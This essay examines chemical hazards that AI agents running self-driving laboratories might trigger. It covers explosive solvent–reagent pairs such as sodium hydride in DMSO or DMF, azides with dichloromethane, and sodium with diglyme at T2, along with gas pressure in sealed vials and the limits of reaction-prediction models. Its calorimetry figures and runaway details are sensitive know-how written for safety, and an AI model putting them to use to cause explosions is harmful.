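Chemists and agents still differ in what they can notice after changing a procedure and in how many changes they make. Stuart describes improvising in 1984, when he was a laboratory technician. Somebody else's samples were filling the fume hood, so he worked with the solvent dimethylformamide at the front, where he could not close the protective window. After about 20 minutes he felt dizzy and put on a respirator, and he felt faint again that evening. The improvisation was a poor decision, but he was there to notice that something was wrong. An agent receives only what its instruments measure, and an instrument chosen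 to measure yield may not detect a leak or slow self-heating. An agent can also keep making changes all night, while a chemist at a bench makes a few and then goes home.

In other respects, agents are easier to control than human chemists. Software can stop an agent every time it names an unlisted chemical, and it can record every change along with the reason given for it. No laboratory could supervise its chemists that closely. The investigators of the T2 explosion had to reconstruct much of what happened from interviews and laboratory tests. If T2 had used a well-built agent and its log had survived the explosion, they could have read this information in the log.

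### What a small quantity limits

Many automated laboratories work with very small amounts, and this objection does more damage to the argument than the other two. A small quantity limits the energy that can come out, whatever the agent puts in the vessel. At 2 kJ per gram, ESCIS's figure for a highly energetic decomposition, the comparison is:

0.2 g × 2 kJ/g = 0.4 kJ

100 g × 2 kJ/g = 200 kJ

The first amount would warm 100 g of water by about one degree, and the second would heat about 600 g from room temperature to boiling. Some explosives release more than 2 kJ per gram, and a solvent that burns in air releases far more because the air supplies the oxygen. But even at 20 kJ per gram, 0.2 g would release only 4 kJ.

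Small vessels also lose heat more easily because volume grows with the cube of a vessel's size while surface area grows only with the square, as the University of Nebraska–Lincoln explains. A vessel of the same shape that holds 500 times as much has about 63 times the surface area, so each gram has roughly an eighth as much surface to lose heat through. In the invented example, 0.2 g of the new mixture would probably cool harmlessly after a failure that would cause a runaway in a large reactor.

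Limiting the energy released does not limit the temperature, though. If no heat escapes, 0.2 g of a decomposing mixture gets just as hot as 100 g, and it can still burst a small container. At UCLA, a student tried to move less than a gram of an unstable peroxide with a metal spatula. The compound reacted violently and shattered its glass vial, and the student went to hospital with cuts to the neck, arms and hands. An enclosure around the robot is worth having because it could contain such fragments.

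A toxic product can be dangerous to breathe even in amounts that release almost no heat. The room also holds more chemicals than a single experiment uses. The robot draws on stock bottles that may hold hundreds of times as much as one vial, and what is left of each experiment usually goes into a shared waste container. After a hundred runs, that container may hold a mixture that nobody chose or assessed.

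The protection also ends when somebody makes a successful recipe on a larger scale. T2's chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, never above 193 °C, and reported no extreme heating. Tests commissioned by the Chemical Safety Board after the accident showed a second, much more violent reaction, between sodium and the solvent, above about 199 °C. The laboratory reactor had needed occasional heating and no cooling, but the plant reactor, which held about 9,300 litres, needed cooling to stay below that temperature. If an agent finds its best solvent in 0.2 g experiments, the chemist who scales up the reaction may likewise have records of many uneventful runs but no measurement of how the mixture behaves at higher temperatures.

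## Solvents and reagents that are dangerous together

At T2, sodium reacted violently with the solvent that the company had chosen for the process. In many hazardous pairs, as in this one, both chemicals are common, there is a good reason to combine them, and published procedures may already do so.

Suppose a campaign uses sodium hydride, a strong base, in tetrahydrofuran, and the reaction is slow because the base hardly dissolves. Changing the solvent to dimethylformamide (DMF) is a standard remedy, and hundreds of papers would support it. An agent that had read those papers could suggest the change for the same reason a chemist would. An agent might propose any of the pairs below, but they do not come from records of what agents have proposed, and people chose the chemicals in every accident described here.

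### Sodium hydride in DMSO, DMF and DMAc

Chemists use sodium hydride to pull a proton off a molecule so that it can react with something else. The hydride is a salt, and the molecules are usually greasy. According to the news article *Chemists continue to forget safety concerns about sodium hydride* (2019), dissolving them together usually takes a polar aprotic solvent, which dissolves salts but has no proton that comes off easily. Three popular choices are dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), DMF and dimethylacetamide (DMAc).

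Sodium hydride is a strong enough base to take a proton from DMSO, releasing hydrogen. The charged fragment left behind is itself a useful base that some chemists make on purpose, but it breaks down when warmed, giving off heat and more gas. DMF decomposes differently, producing gases that include hydrogen, methane and carbon monoxide.

*Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions* (Yang, 2020) presents measurements that Yang's team at the agricultural company Corteva had published in *Organic Process Research & Development*. The team used accelerating rate calorimetry (ARC), which warms a few grams of a mixture in small steps and waits after each one. Once the mixture begins to heat itself, the instrument keeps the surroundings at the same temperature, so very little heat escapes. These conditions are much closer to those inside a large, badly cooled batch than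 the conditions in a flask on a bench are.

With sodium hydride in DMSO, the main release of heat began at 56.8 °C. The mixture burst a test cell built to withstand about 1,000 bar and knocked the instrument's housing out of place. It released a total of 810 joules per gram, about eight times what ESCIS gives as typical for an intended reaction. Yang's team classed it as explosive by the Yoshida correlation, a rule of thumb that uses the onset temperature and the energy released.

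The team also recorded a smaller event, between 39 and 120 °C, in which gas raised the pressure from about 9 bar to 89 bar. According to the University of Iowa's *Safety Minute* (2023), the event began 109 minutes into the test and ended at 635 minutes, so the pressure was building for almost nine hours. The two temperature ranges overlap, and the figures may come from separate runs. The reaction would not necessarily follow the same timetable in a flask, because the instrument warms its samples slowly and holds them at each step.

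For DMF, the team compared two mixtures:

| | Less hydride | More hydride |
|---|---|---|
| Self-heating begins | 76.1 °C | 39.8 °C |
| Fastest self-heating | 7 °C per minute | 635 °C per minute |
| Heat released per gram | 528 J | More than 602 J |

The heat released follows from the temperature rise in the test. Some of the heat goes into the metal cell, and a factor φ corrects for that:

Q = φ × c × ΔT

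Here c is again the heat capacity and ΔT is the measured rise. For the mixture with less hydride, the cell and its contents warmed by 124.6 K:

2.11 × 2.01 × 124.6 ≈ 528 J per gram

If the test cell had absorbed no heat, the mixture's temperature would have risen by 2.11 × 124.6, or about 263 K. A large reactor has much less metal per gram of contents, so its φ is close to 1 and the temperature of its contents rises by nearly the full amount. The figure for the other mixture is a minimum because that test stopped at 200 °C.

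An onset of 76 °C looks manageable for a reaction that runs at room temperature, but many reactions normally run at 40 °C. The two mixtures differed only in concentration, so a reviewer who had seen only the figure for the weaker mixture would have misjudged the stronger one.

Yang's team found similar behaviour in DMAc, so swapping one of these three solvents for another doesn't solve the problem. The usual alternative is to keep the hydride and use tetrahydrofuran, which does not decompose in this way, though the reaction may be slower and still gives off hydrogen. A chemist can also keep the polar solvent and use a milder base, if one is strong enough to remove the proton.

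### DMSO and what people dissolve in it

DMSO dissolves an unusually wide range of substances and boils at 189 °C, so it is an obvious suggestion when something will not dissolve or a reaction needs more heat. Yang warns that almost anything dissolved in it will cause the kind of trouble that Merck found in its own DMSO mixtures. His team measured several mixtures by DSC, with potassium sulfate as a comparison:

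| Mixed with DMSO | Decomposition begins | Heat per gram of DMSO |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium sulfate | About 296 °C | 658 J |
| Potassium carbonate | 257 °C | 1,060 J |
| Sodium methoxide in methanol | 238 °C | 1,354 J |
| Sodium hydroxide in water | 235 °C | 852 J |

Potassium carbonate, a common Suzuki base, lowered the onset by 39 K compared with the sulfate and raised the heat by about 60%. A coupling at 80 °C would still be more than 170 K below the onset, so forbidding the pair outright would be excessive. The figures also show roughly how much higher the onset is with a milder base than with sodium hydride. Part of the gap between 57 °C and 235 °C comes from the instruments, because ARC is more sensitive than DSC and usually detects an onset at a lower temperature.

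Wang, Richter and colleagues (2014), in *Safe Scale-Up of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Processes with Dimethyl Sulfoxide as the Solvent*, studied two pharmaceutical reactions and likewise judged that a violent decomposition was unlikely but would be severe. They thought it would start with a failure of the heating control or an outside source of heat. For such a combination of solvent and reagent, a heater that cannot reach the decomposition temperature may be a better safeguard than a different solvent.

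Several of the DSC peaks were sharp and narrow, which Yang says is characteristic of an autocatalytic reaction, one in which a product speeds up the reaction that makes it. A mixture can therefore sit at a constant temperature for a long time, apparently stable, while that product accumulates, and then decompose quickly. The formula for the time to maximum rate can give far too long a time for such a reaction because it uses the initial heat output, which may be close to zero.

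Acids and bromides are also dangerous with DMSO. In 1983 a mixture of DMSO and a sulfonic acid exploded in a 2,000-gallon reactor at only 60 °C. Two large explosions, in 1977 and 1979, occurred while people were distilling mixtures containing potassium bromide to recover DMSO. In 1991 an old mixture containing an organic bromide exploded during vacuum distillation, and investigators found hydrogen bromide among its breakdown products.

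Potassium bromide can end up in the vessel without anyone choosing it, because it is the ordinary by-product when an organic bromide reacts in the presence of a potassium base. An agent could propose an organic bromide, potassium carbonate and DMSO, and a check of those three inputs would not include the potassium bromide that forms. The three distillation accidents also happened after the reaction was over, in a step that a search space of ligands, bases and solvents usually omits. Chemists can often wash DMSO out with water instead of heating it for hours.

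Some reagents are safe to combine with DMSO only at low temperature. Chemists combine DMSO with oxalyl chloride in the Swern oxidation, a standard way of turning an alcohol into an aldehyde or ketone, but they do so far below freezing. At room temperature the two have reacted explosively. A fixed menu could include both chemicals for good reasons, and an optimizer could cause an explosion just by raising the temperature.

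### DMF as a reactant

Chemists often make acid chlorides with thionyl chloride and a few drops of DMF as a catalyst. The mixture can decompose if DMF is used as the solvent, which might seem sensible when the starting acid doesn't dissolve. Yang cites a runaway that Eastman Kodak reported in 1977 and a sudden rise in heat and pressure in a 400-litre reactor, where operators were distilling the mixture under vacuum to remove sulfur dioxide. A common alternative is to use toluene as the solvent and keep DMF to a catalytic amount. Even an accurate record that the laboratory had used DMF with thionyl chloride many times would not settle whether it was safe to use DMF as the solvent.

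Sodium borohydride, which chemists use to add hydrogen to a molecule, dissolves well in DMF but can also react with it. At one plant, a saturated solution of it in DMF exploded at 17 °C, about room temperature, and the gases it released caught fire. Chemists commonly use an alcohol as the solvent for borohydride reductions, but alcohols react with borohydride to release hydrogen, so the vessel needs a vent.

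DMF is also a fuel. When a chemist added chromium trioxide, an oxidant, to a solution in DMF, a flame flashed from the surface and sprayed the solution around the inside of the fume hood. Yang lists explosions of DMF with two other oxidants, potassium permanganate and mCPBA. A planner might pick DMF because it dissolves both the oxidant and the molecule to be oxidized, but this also brings the oxidant into close contact with the fuel. The substitute has to be a solvent that resists the particular oxidant, such as water for permanganate.

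### Azide salts and dichloromethane

Sodium azide is a cheap reagent for attaching nitrogen to a molecule, and dichloromethane is a solvent that dissolves most organic compounds and evaporates easily. Stanford University tells its researchers never to use the two together, because they can react to form explosive diazidomethane. The university gives the same warning for chloroform and also warns against concentrating mixtures that contain azide by evaporation or distillation.

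Two industrial chemists, Daniel Treitler and Simon Leung, are even firmer in their editorial *How Dangerous Is Too Dangerous?* (2022). They argue that some reactions are too risky for a general-purpose laboratory whatever precautions people take, including any that combine an inorganic azide with dichloromethane.

Dichloromethane often comes into contact with the azide after the reaction. A chemist may run the reaction in a suitable solvent and then use dichloromethane to extract the product. In Amphoteros' *Safety first* (2014), the head of a chemistry laboratory writes that he has repeatedly found students doing this even though everyone knows about the danger. He blames habit, since they use dichloromethane to work up nearly everything else. His post links to a 2008 journal paper by Conrow and Dean on a diazidomethane explosion.

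A safety check of an agent's proposal would therefore have to cover the work-up and the waste container as well as the reaction solvent. Acetonitrile is one possible substitute for dichloromethane. According to a reader's comment under the Amphoteros post, a laboratory had several explosions when it scaled up a published azide procedure in dichloromethane, and switching to acetonitrile ended them. The comment is second-hand, but it is consistent with the general warning to avoid halogenated solvents.

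### Sodium and diglyme at T2

T2's fuel additive was a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. In the first step of making it, molten sodium reacted with methylcyclopentadiene in the solvent diglyme. Diglyme is an ether, and chemists ordinarily regard ethers as compatible with sodium; many have dried ethers over it. Diglyme also boils well above sodium's melting point, so it is convenient for a reaction that needs liquid sodium.

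Operators heated the mixture until the sodium melted at about 99 °C. They turned the heating off at about 149 °C, when the reaction was producing enough heat to keep warming the mixture, and started cooling it at about 182 °C. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives the normal temperature for this step as about 177 °C, which is only 22 °C below the point where sodium began to react strongly with the diglyme.

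To find out which chemicals were responsible, the Board's testers left out the methylcyclopentadiene. Sodium and diglyme alone still burst a sealed test cell. With the full recipe, the temperature rose at up to 1,300 °C per minute and the pressure at about 2,200 bar per minute. Tests in open cells had been far milder, with peak pressures below 7 bar, because some of the liquid evaporated and took heat with it. A laboratory that ran only the open test could easily have thought the recipe much less dangerous than it was.

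At 1:23 pm on 19 December 2007, the operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later. The Board estimates that the explosion was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT. It killed four people, including a co-owner, and injured 32, of whom 28 worked at neighbouring businesses.

A solvent that does not react with sodium at any temperature the process could reach would have removed this hazard. The Board instead examined the reactor's pressure relief. The reactor had a rupture disk, a seal that breaks to release pressure, which T2 had set at about 28 bar. Once the sodium was reacting with the diglyme, a vent of any size set at that pressure would probably have opened too late. A disk set at about 5 bar would probably have broken during the intended reaction, and the boiling solvent would have carried heat out of the vessel before the diglyme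 reaction could start.

Fatal runaway reactions have continued since T2, sometimes with ordinary ingredients. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *CSB: Runaway Reaction Led to Fatal 2024 Explosion at Kentucky Facility* (2026) reports the Board's findings on a plant that made caramel colouring. The sugar decomposed in a runaway reaction, the vent could not relieve the pressure fast enough, and two workers died.

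### Delay, temperature and scale

In many of these cases, an agent would get the result it was looking for before the danger appeared. A good yield after two hours doesn't show what the mixture will do if it stays in the vessel overnight, and the agent may already be planning the next experiment. Azide and dichloromethane can form an explosive with no obvious sign until somebody evaporates the solvent. T2 had made 174 batches before the one that destroyed the plant.

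Temperature matters for nearly all of these pairs, but no single limit would have made them all safe. Sodium hydride in DMF can start to heat itself at 40 °C. The sodium at T2 was safe with diglyme at 177 °C but reacted disastrously with it above 199 °C. The borohydride solution exploded at 17 °C. A rule that keeps an agent below 60 °C would help with only some of these pairs.

Most of the worst accidents of this kind happened in chemical plants, but one explosion on Yang's list involved only 12 millilitres of DMSO. It happened while researchers were scaling up the synthesis of a porous material containing ytterbium. Scaling up can mean going from a small vial to a slightly larger one, and a self-driving laboratory might do that without anyone regarding it as a new process.

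Yang says that most reactive incidents occur in research laboratories. The Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious incidents that occurred in the United States between 1980 and 2001, and found that 70% were in chemical manufacturing. Both could be true if laboratories have many small incidents and plants have fewer, larger ones. In more than half of the Board's cases, the chemicals were not on the lists that trigger the main American process-safety rules. Those lists cover individually dangerous chemicals, so they are poorly suited to finding dangerous pairs.

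### Why hazardous procedures stay in print

Reports of sodium hydride exploding in polar aprotic solvents go back to the 1960s. Sheng and Yang report in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents* that four major journals still publish more than 120 papers a year using these combinations. Yang's team counted 67 to 94 papers a year in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* alone between 2014 and 2018. Sheng and Yang suspect the hazard gets too little attention because the combinations are so widely used.

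The numbers do suggest that most small, cool runs end without an explosion. They are weaker evidence of safety than they look, though. Suppose a laboratory has run a pair 100 times with no accident. If the true accident rate were 3% per run, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An accident rate of nearly 3% would still be compatible with the published record at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate a robot running the pair every night for a year could expect about ten accidents. The record is also biased, since chemists publish the runs that gave a product. It covers mainly the temperatures and amounts they used, and an agent may choose different ones.

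Some chemists know about a hazard and judge it acceptable in their case. *Tetrabutylammonium iodide-catalyzed oxidative α-azidation of β-ketocarbonyl compounds using sodium azide* includes a safety note about azides and halogenated solvents. The team showed that the reaction also works in other solvents, and argues that dichloroethane, the solvent it mainly used, reacts with azide only slowly. Its general procedure still uses dichloroethane, followed by dichloromethane in the work-up. That may have been defensible for a small experiment by people who had thought about the risk, but someone who copies the procedure without the note won't see their reasoning.

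Journals can correct a procedure, but the correction may not reach everyone who uses the procedure. In the *Correction to “Copper-Catalyzed Azide–Alkyne Cycloaddition of Hydrazoic Acid Formed In Situ…”* (2022), Jankovič, Virant and Gazvoda wrote that readers should not treat their safety claims about hydrazoic acid, which is toxic and explosive, as authoritative in all circumstances. They added that the large-scale work they had cited was about keeping the concentration of the acid very low. Treitler and Leung wrote their editorial in response to the same procedure, and one of their concerns was that its work-up may include dichloromethane, a solvent the correction does not mention.

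According to slides published by Purdue University, a reagent that a paper had presented as "intrinsically safe" turned out to be explosive as a solid. The journal's website shows a correction, but the downloadable PDF does not. An agent that works from downloaded PDFs would get the original claim.

Patents are an even less reliable source of safety information. The Chemical Safety Board says they generally document the chemistry of a process and not its hazards. A 1960 patent, which the Board lists in connection with T2's process, had suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's working temperature. Apart from patents, the Board found little published information on how to make T2's product and nothing specific about its reactivity hazards.

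Stuart gives a smaller example from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, where chemists had two fires in a year while following a patented route that combines sodium borohydride with trifluoroacetic acid. Powdered borohydride dissolves so quickly that it releases hydrogen uncontrollably. Pellets dissolve more slowly, but the patent did not mention them. An agent could therefore follow the patent correctly, order the right chemical and still cause a fire.

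Chemists also modify published procedures. In 2014, a University of Minnesota student was making an azide compound by a procedure that, according to UC San Diego's *Lessons Learned*, combined changes to several published versions. An explosion broke every side of the fume hood and sent the student to hospital with burns and cuts from glass. The published versions had worked, but that did not show that the modified procedure was safe.

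The warnings that exist are scattered. Berkeley Lab's *Chemical Safety Alerts* refers readers to a chemistry blog and to separate papers on pharmaceutical manufacturing for information on runaway decomposition of DMSO. A chemist looking for a better solvent would have little reason to read these sources. Reactivity databases gather some of this information in one place, including warnings about pairs such as Oxyma and DIC, which chemists often use together to make amides.

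People can also miss known hazards when they search the literature for something else. Before a toxic release at its plant in Georgia in 2004, MFG Chemical had reviewed the literature on its process. The Chemical Safety Board found that information on the hazards was readily available, but the company had concentrated on patent restrictions. Its bench tests, designed to raise the yield and lower the cost, did not reveal a highly exothermic decomposition. The release sent 154 people to hospital. An agent told to improve a yield might search in much the same way unless it was also told to look for hazards.

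Asking a language model a vague question about a solvent may not help much. In 2023 Stuart asked ChatGPT about the risks of DMF in the laboratory. The answer mentioned that DMF can react with strong acids or bases but did not name sodium hydride, borohydride or any of the oxidants. It also called DMF highly flammable, a claim ChatGPT withdrew after further questions. This is poor evidence about a current agent because models have improved greatly since then, and the test was difficult because the question named only one chemical. Stuart advises making safety questions complete, clear and specific, which for these pairs means naming both chemicals, the temperature, the amount and how long they will stay together.

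## By-products, gas and pressure when the reaction type changes

Unwanted reactions caused most of the accidents with DMSO, DMF and azides, but many useful reactions release gas even when they go as planned. Chemists normally run them in a vessel that lets the gas out. A robot set up for Suzuki couplings may not have one, since a sealed vial suits that reaction well. Its by-products, a salt and a boron compound, stay in the liquid.

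Suppose an agent in such a campaign is working with a molecule that has a Boc group, a protecting group that temporarily keeps an amine from reacting. The agent gets a good yield in the coupling and decides to remove the Boc group with acid in the same sealed vial. This is a textbook step, and it would probably give the right product. It would also turn each Boc group into a molecule of carbon dioxide and usually one of isobutene, which is also a gas at room temperature. Any potassium carbonate left over from the coupling would give off more carbon dioxide as soon as the acid reached it.

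A new reaction class makes different substances, which the vessel, vent and waste bottle were not chosen to handle. A new solvent can also be dangerous, but the reaction still makes the same substances as long as the solvent behaves as a solvent.

### What else forms in the vessel

A by-product forms alongside the product in the intended reaction, so it appears in the balanced equation, whereas a side product comes from a competing reaction. *DeepMech* (2025), which describes a program for predicting how reactions proceed, distinguishes the two. One of its examples is the Appel reaction, which turns an alcohol into an alkyl halide and also makes triphenylphosphine oxide, a by-product that is hard to separate.

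By-products can also differ within a reaction class. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) used a model called FlowER to predict how several standard coupling reagents would form the same amide, and the by-products differed. One of the reagents, DCC, leaves a urea that barely dissolves and can block a needle or a filter. Another, CDI, gives off carbon dioxide. An agent that swapped DCC for CDI would still be doing amide couplings, but it would have to manage pressure instead of clogging. A change of class is therefore a useful warning sign but not the only one.

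An intermediate is a compound that forms in one step of a synthesis and is used up in a later one. Chemists who want to replace the amine group on a benzene-like ring often go through a diazonium salt, an intermediate that is usually manageable in cold solution but may explode if it dries out. A robot running a series of Suzuki reactions can leave a vial standing for an hour while waiting for the analyser with little effect, but the same pause at the same temperature could be a serious mistake if the vial held a diazonium salt.

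Accumulation is the build-up of a reagent that has gone into the vessel but has not yet reacted. It determines X in Stoessel's formula, the fraction that multiplies the adiabatic temperature rise. Suppose a pump adds a reagent steadily over a time τ, and the reagent reacts at a rate proportional to how much of it is present. The unreacted fraction at the end of the feed is then:

X = (1 − e^(−kτ)) / (kτ)

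Here k is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time it takes half of the reagent to react. For the same two-hour feed, X is about 2% if the half-life is two minutes and 72% if it is two hours. In the second case, most of the heat and gas is released after the feed ends, when switching off the pump no longer helps. A feed programme that is safe for a fast reaction can therefore be unsafe for a slow one.

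An induction period is a delay at the start of a reaction when almost nothing seems to happen. Grignard reagents, which chemists make from magnesium and an organic halide, are notorious for this because the metal's oxide layer must break down first. If an impatient chemist adds more halide during the delay, all of it may react at once. An agent could make the same mistake if it finds no product after ten minutes and concludes that the conditions are too mild. It might then add reagent or raise the temperature, which would often be the right decision in a slow coupling reaction.

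### Where the gas comes from

Four gases come up often in routine synthesis.

| Gas | Reactions that release it | Equipment assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Decarboxylation (removing an acid group from a molecule); removal of Boc and similar protecting groups; amide coupling with CDI | The vial can stay sealed |
| Nitrogen | Cyclopropanation and other reactions of diazo compounds; replacement of a diazonium group | The vent is wide enough |
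| Hydrogen | Alkylation with sodium hydride and reduction with other hydrides, especially during the quench, when water or alcohol destroys what is left | The enclosure's filter will take care of any fumes |
| Oxygen | Epoxidation and other oxidations with hydrogen peroxide, when some of the peroxide decomposes | Nitrogen above the liquid keeps oxygen away |

A vent that is wide enough for one reaction can be too narrow for another that releases no more gas but releases it faster. Diazo compounds often need a metal catalyst to lose their nitrogen, and if the catalyst is slow to start, a lot of the compound can accumulate. Fifty millilitres of nitrogen released over two hours flows at about 0.4 mL a minute, but the same volume released in ten seconds flows at 300 mL a minute, and the vent may be only a needle. Foam can also carry solids into the vent and block it.

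Some laboratory enclosures pass their air through activated carbon and return it to the room. The carbon traps most solvent vapours well, but it does not trap hydrogen, which is colourless, odourless and very easy to ignite. In 2019, a hydrogen explosion killed four workers at a silicone plant in Illinois. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021), an operator had pumped in the wrong chemical from a drum that looked the same as the right one. The mixture foamed over and released hydrogen through an open hatch into the building, where a fan that brought in outside air may have helped mix it into an explosive cloud. The workers could see the foam, but the building had no gas detector, and they did not realize that they had to leave.

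Chemists often keep nitrogen above a flammable solvent so that its vapour can't burn. The nitrogen keeps out oxygen from the room, but hydrogen peroxide can decompose and release oxygen inside the liquid. Traces of many metals, including palladium, speed up this decomposition. An agent that added a peroxide oxidation directly after a Suzuki coupling would put peroxide into a vial that already contained palladium from the coupling.

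### Two millimoles in a small vial

The pressure in a sealed vial is easy to estimate. Two millimoles (mmol) of a typical drug-like molecule weigh roughly half a gram to a gram. If each molecule releases one molecule of gas, the ideal gas law gives the volume at 25 °C and 1 atm:

V = nRT / P = 0.002 × 0.0821 × 298 / 1 ≈ 0.049 L

Here n is the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvin, P the pressure and R the gas constant. The gas would fill about 49 mL. If the vial has only 4 mL of headspace, the space above the liquid, the gas adds:

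49 / 4 ≈ 12 atm

In the Boc example, the carbon dioxide alone could produce this much pressure, without the isobutene. The actual pressure would be somewhat lower because some of the gas dissolves, and carbon dioxide dissolves more readily than hydrogen. Heating the vial to 80 °C would raise the gas pressure by about a fifth and add the pressure of the solvent vapour.

The reaction vials in Chemglass' *CG-4912 TRAYS* hold about 4 to 40 mL and have caps designed to release excess pressure above 150 psig, about 10 atm above room pressure. Twelve atmospheres exceeds that limit, so the vial would probably vent rather than burst, provided the gas formed slowly enough for the cap to release it in time.

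Other small containers have very different pressure limits. Biotage (2020) rates its sealed microwave vials to 30 bar (about 30 atm), or 20 bar for the largest size, so they would hold the gas. MilliporeSigma's *Ace pressure tube* lists a heavy-walled tube that is rated to 150 psig but not guaranteed against breaking under pressure. For gas-analysis vials, MicroSolv (2024) reports that most caps without pressure relief fail at about 10 bar, and that the seal fails before the glass. According to MicroSolv's *Pressure Performance of Headspace Vials and Closures* (2012), the limit also depends on the temperature and on how well the cap was crimped.

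The weakest container may be the vial that holds the sample for analysis. MicroSolv's *What are the Temperature and Pressure Limits for Amber Glass Autosampler Vials* (2020) recommends against pressurizing these vials above 1 psi, or about 0.07 atm. With 1 mL of space above the sample, about 3 micromoles of gas would raise the pressure to that limit. A robot could exceed it by capping a sample that is still giving off gas.

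Working on a small scale limits the energy a reaction can release, but not necessarily the pressure, which depends on the amount of gas divided by the headspace. For example, 0.2 mmol in 0.4 mL also gives 12 atm. Many screening experiments are safe because they use very little material in a relatively roomy vial. In the original 4 mL, 0.1 mmol would add only about 0.6 atm. That protection is lost if an agent finds good conditions and repeats them with twenty times as much material in the same vial.

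### A relief system sized for another recipe

Before the 2024 explosion at the Kentucky caramel-colouring plant, the company had found the gas problem in one of its products. The Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the history back to 2003, when another vessel at the site burst and killed a worker. In 2012 the company tested the recipe it considered most hazardous because it gave off the most heat. The ingredients produced a large amount of gas when hot in a closed container. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made this product but left its other two reactors unchanged, and it never found out which ingredient produced the gas.

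The Board's later tests showed that it was the sugar, which the plant's other products also needed. In 2021 the plant installed two more reactors and copied their relief system from one of the unmodified reactors, for which it had no design records. One of the new reactors exploded while making a product that the plant had made since at least 2012.

At 2:39 pm on the day of the explosion, the reactor's vent valve failed closed, for reasons the Board could not establish. Steam kept heating the mixture for about eight minutes. The sugar then decomposed, releasing carbon dioxide and producing heat faster than the cooling water could remove it. At 2:54 the emergency relief system opened as designed. The pressure dropped briefly and then climbed again, and three minutes later the reactor burst. The last recorded pressure was 237 psig, in a vessel rated for 75 psig. The relief system would have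 had to be four times larger to prevent the burst.

When the Board's laboratory heated the same ingredients in a closed test vessel, the pressure peaked at 1,509 psig. After the vessel cooled to room temperature, the pressure was still 391 psig because carbon dioxide, unlike steam, did not condense. An automated laboratory with pressure gauges on its vials could use the same check to tell gas from solvent vapour.

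The supplier's safety data sheet for the sugar did not warn about the decomposition, although the Board found another supplier's sheet that did. An agent that checked only the first sheet would have found no warning of this hazard.

The case involved a 2,500-gallon reactor running a familiar recipe, so it is weak evidence of how often a new reaction class causes problems in a vial. But the company's mistake could easily recur in an automated laboratory. It specified the larger relief valves for a product, although the gas came from an ingredient. A laboratory might similarly require vented vials for removing Boc groups, then let an agent run a CDI coupling in a sealed one.

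Gas can also come from steps that few people would think of as reactions, such as drying. Chemical Processing's *CSB Investigation* describes a 2020 explosion at the manufacturer Optima Belle, where a compound decomposed while the company was drying it. The gases pushed the pressure in the dryer above its design limit, and the explosion released toxic chlorine.

### What a yield measurement leaves out

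Laboratories often measure yield by chromatography, which separates a small sample of the liquid into its components and measures the amount of each. Most of the gas has gone by then. The heat leaves no trace in the sample, and an unstable intermediate may have decomposed or reacted with the liquid that the robot used to dilute the sample. Two experiments with an 80% yield therefore have the same f(x) in the expected-improvement formula, even if one nearly burst its vial.

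An optimizer may favour conditions that release gas. *DeepMech* points out that removing a by-product can shift a reaction towards the desired product, and a gas leaves the liquid by itself. If solvent also escapes through a leaking cap, the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated, and the measured yield may be too high unless the sample contains a reference compound.

A pressure sensor and a thermometer in the liquid would detect much of this. Weighing the vial before the reaction and after venting is cheaper, but it works only for some gases and comes too late to protect the first vial. Two millimoles of carbon dioxide weigh 88 mg, which a laboratory balance detects easily. The same amount of hydrogen weighs only 4 mg, a loss that a little evaporating solvent could also cause.

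### Which by-products an agent could predict

Unlike a numerical optimizer, an agent can write down the reaction and check which atoms are missing from the product. Subtracting the product of the Boc removal from the starting material leaves C₅H₈O₂. These atoms leave as two gases, carbon dioxide (CO₂) and isobutene (C₄H₈). Predicting this requires knowledge of the mechanism, the sequence of steps by which the bonds change, because the formula alone could also describe a single liquid compound. For a reaction this common, a current language model has very likely learned the answer from textbooks.

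A balanced equation covers only the reaction as written. It leaves out competing reactions, decomposition and the effects of impurities, such as palladium in a peroxide oxidation. The equation for an amide coupling does not show that two common reagents for it, Oxyma and DIC, can react with each other to form hydrogen cyanide. An equation also does not show how fast a gas will form.

Published reaction records often omit by-products, even those that an equation would include. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) describes two tasks in which models work out the steps of a reaction. In one they receive all the final products, and in the other, which is harder, they receive only the main product. An agent that has learned from ordinary reaction records has information closer to what the harder task provides.

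FlowER tracks every atom and electron, which prevents the common error of letting some vanish from a prediction. Joung and colleagues compared it with a model that writes molecules as strings of text. Only 14% or 17% of that model's single-step predictions conserved all the atoms and electrons, depending on how the molecules were written. Yet its better version reached the recorded product on the first attempt for 92% of reactions, against 89% for FlowER. A model can therefore predict the product very well and still be unreliable about everything else in the vessel.

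FlowER keeps count of atoms, but its training data contain little about side reactions. Joung and colleagues prepared the data from patents and kept only the steps that led to the recorded products. The model also does not account for temperature or concentration, which often determine whether a side reaction matters.

FlowER's accuracy varied most on unfamiliar chemistry. On 12 reaction types missing from its training data, its success rate ranged from 0% to over 90% and was highest for reactions whose steps resembled ones it had learned. In another test, on 22,000 patent reactions without an assigned class, it found the recorded product for only 351, although the search was narrow.

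Tests of general language models also give reason for caution, though they do not measure by-product prediction directly. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, worked backwards from products to starting materials. Its accuracy fell from about 83% for known reactions to 25% for unknown ones. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests newer models on whether standard reactions will work. A simple statistical model beat every language model in every reaction class, except for Claude Opus 5 on one type of coupling, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because the statistical model was trained on the developers' own laboratory data. Most of the language models outside the Claude family also overestimated how often reactions would work. A model that can't predict when a Suzuki coupling will fail is unlikely to predict well what forms instead.

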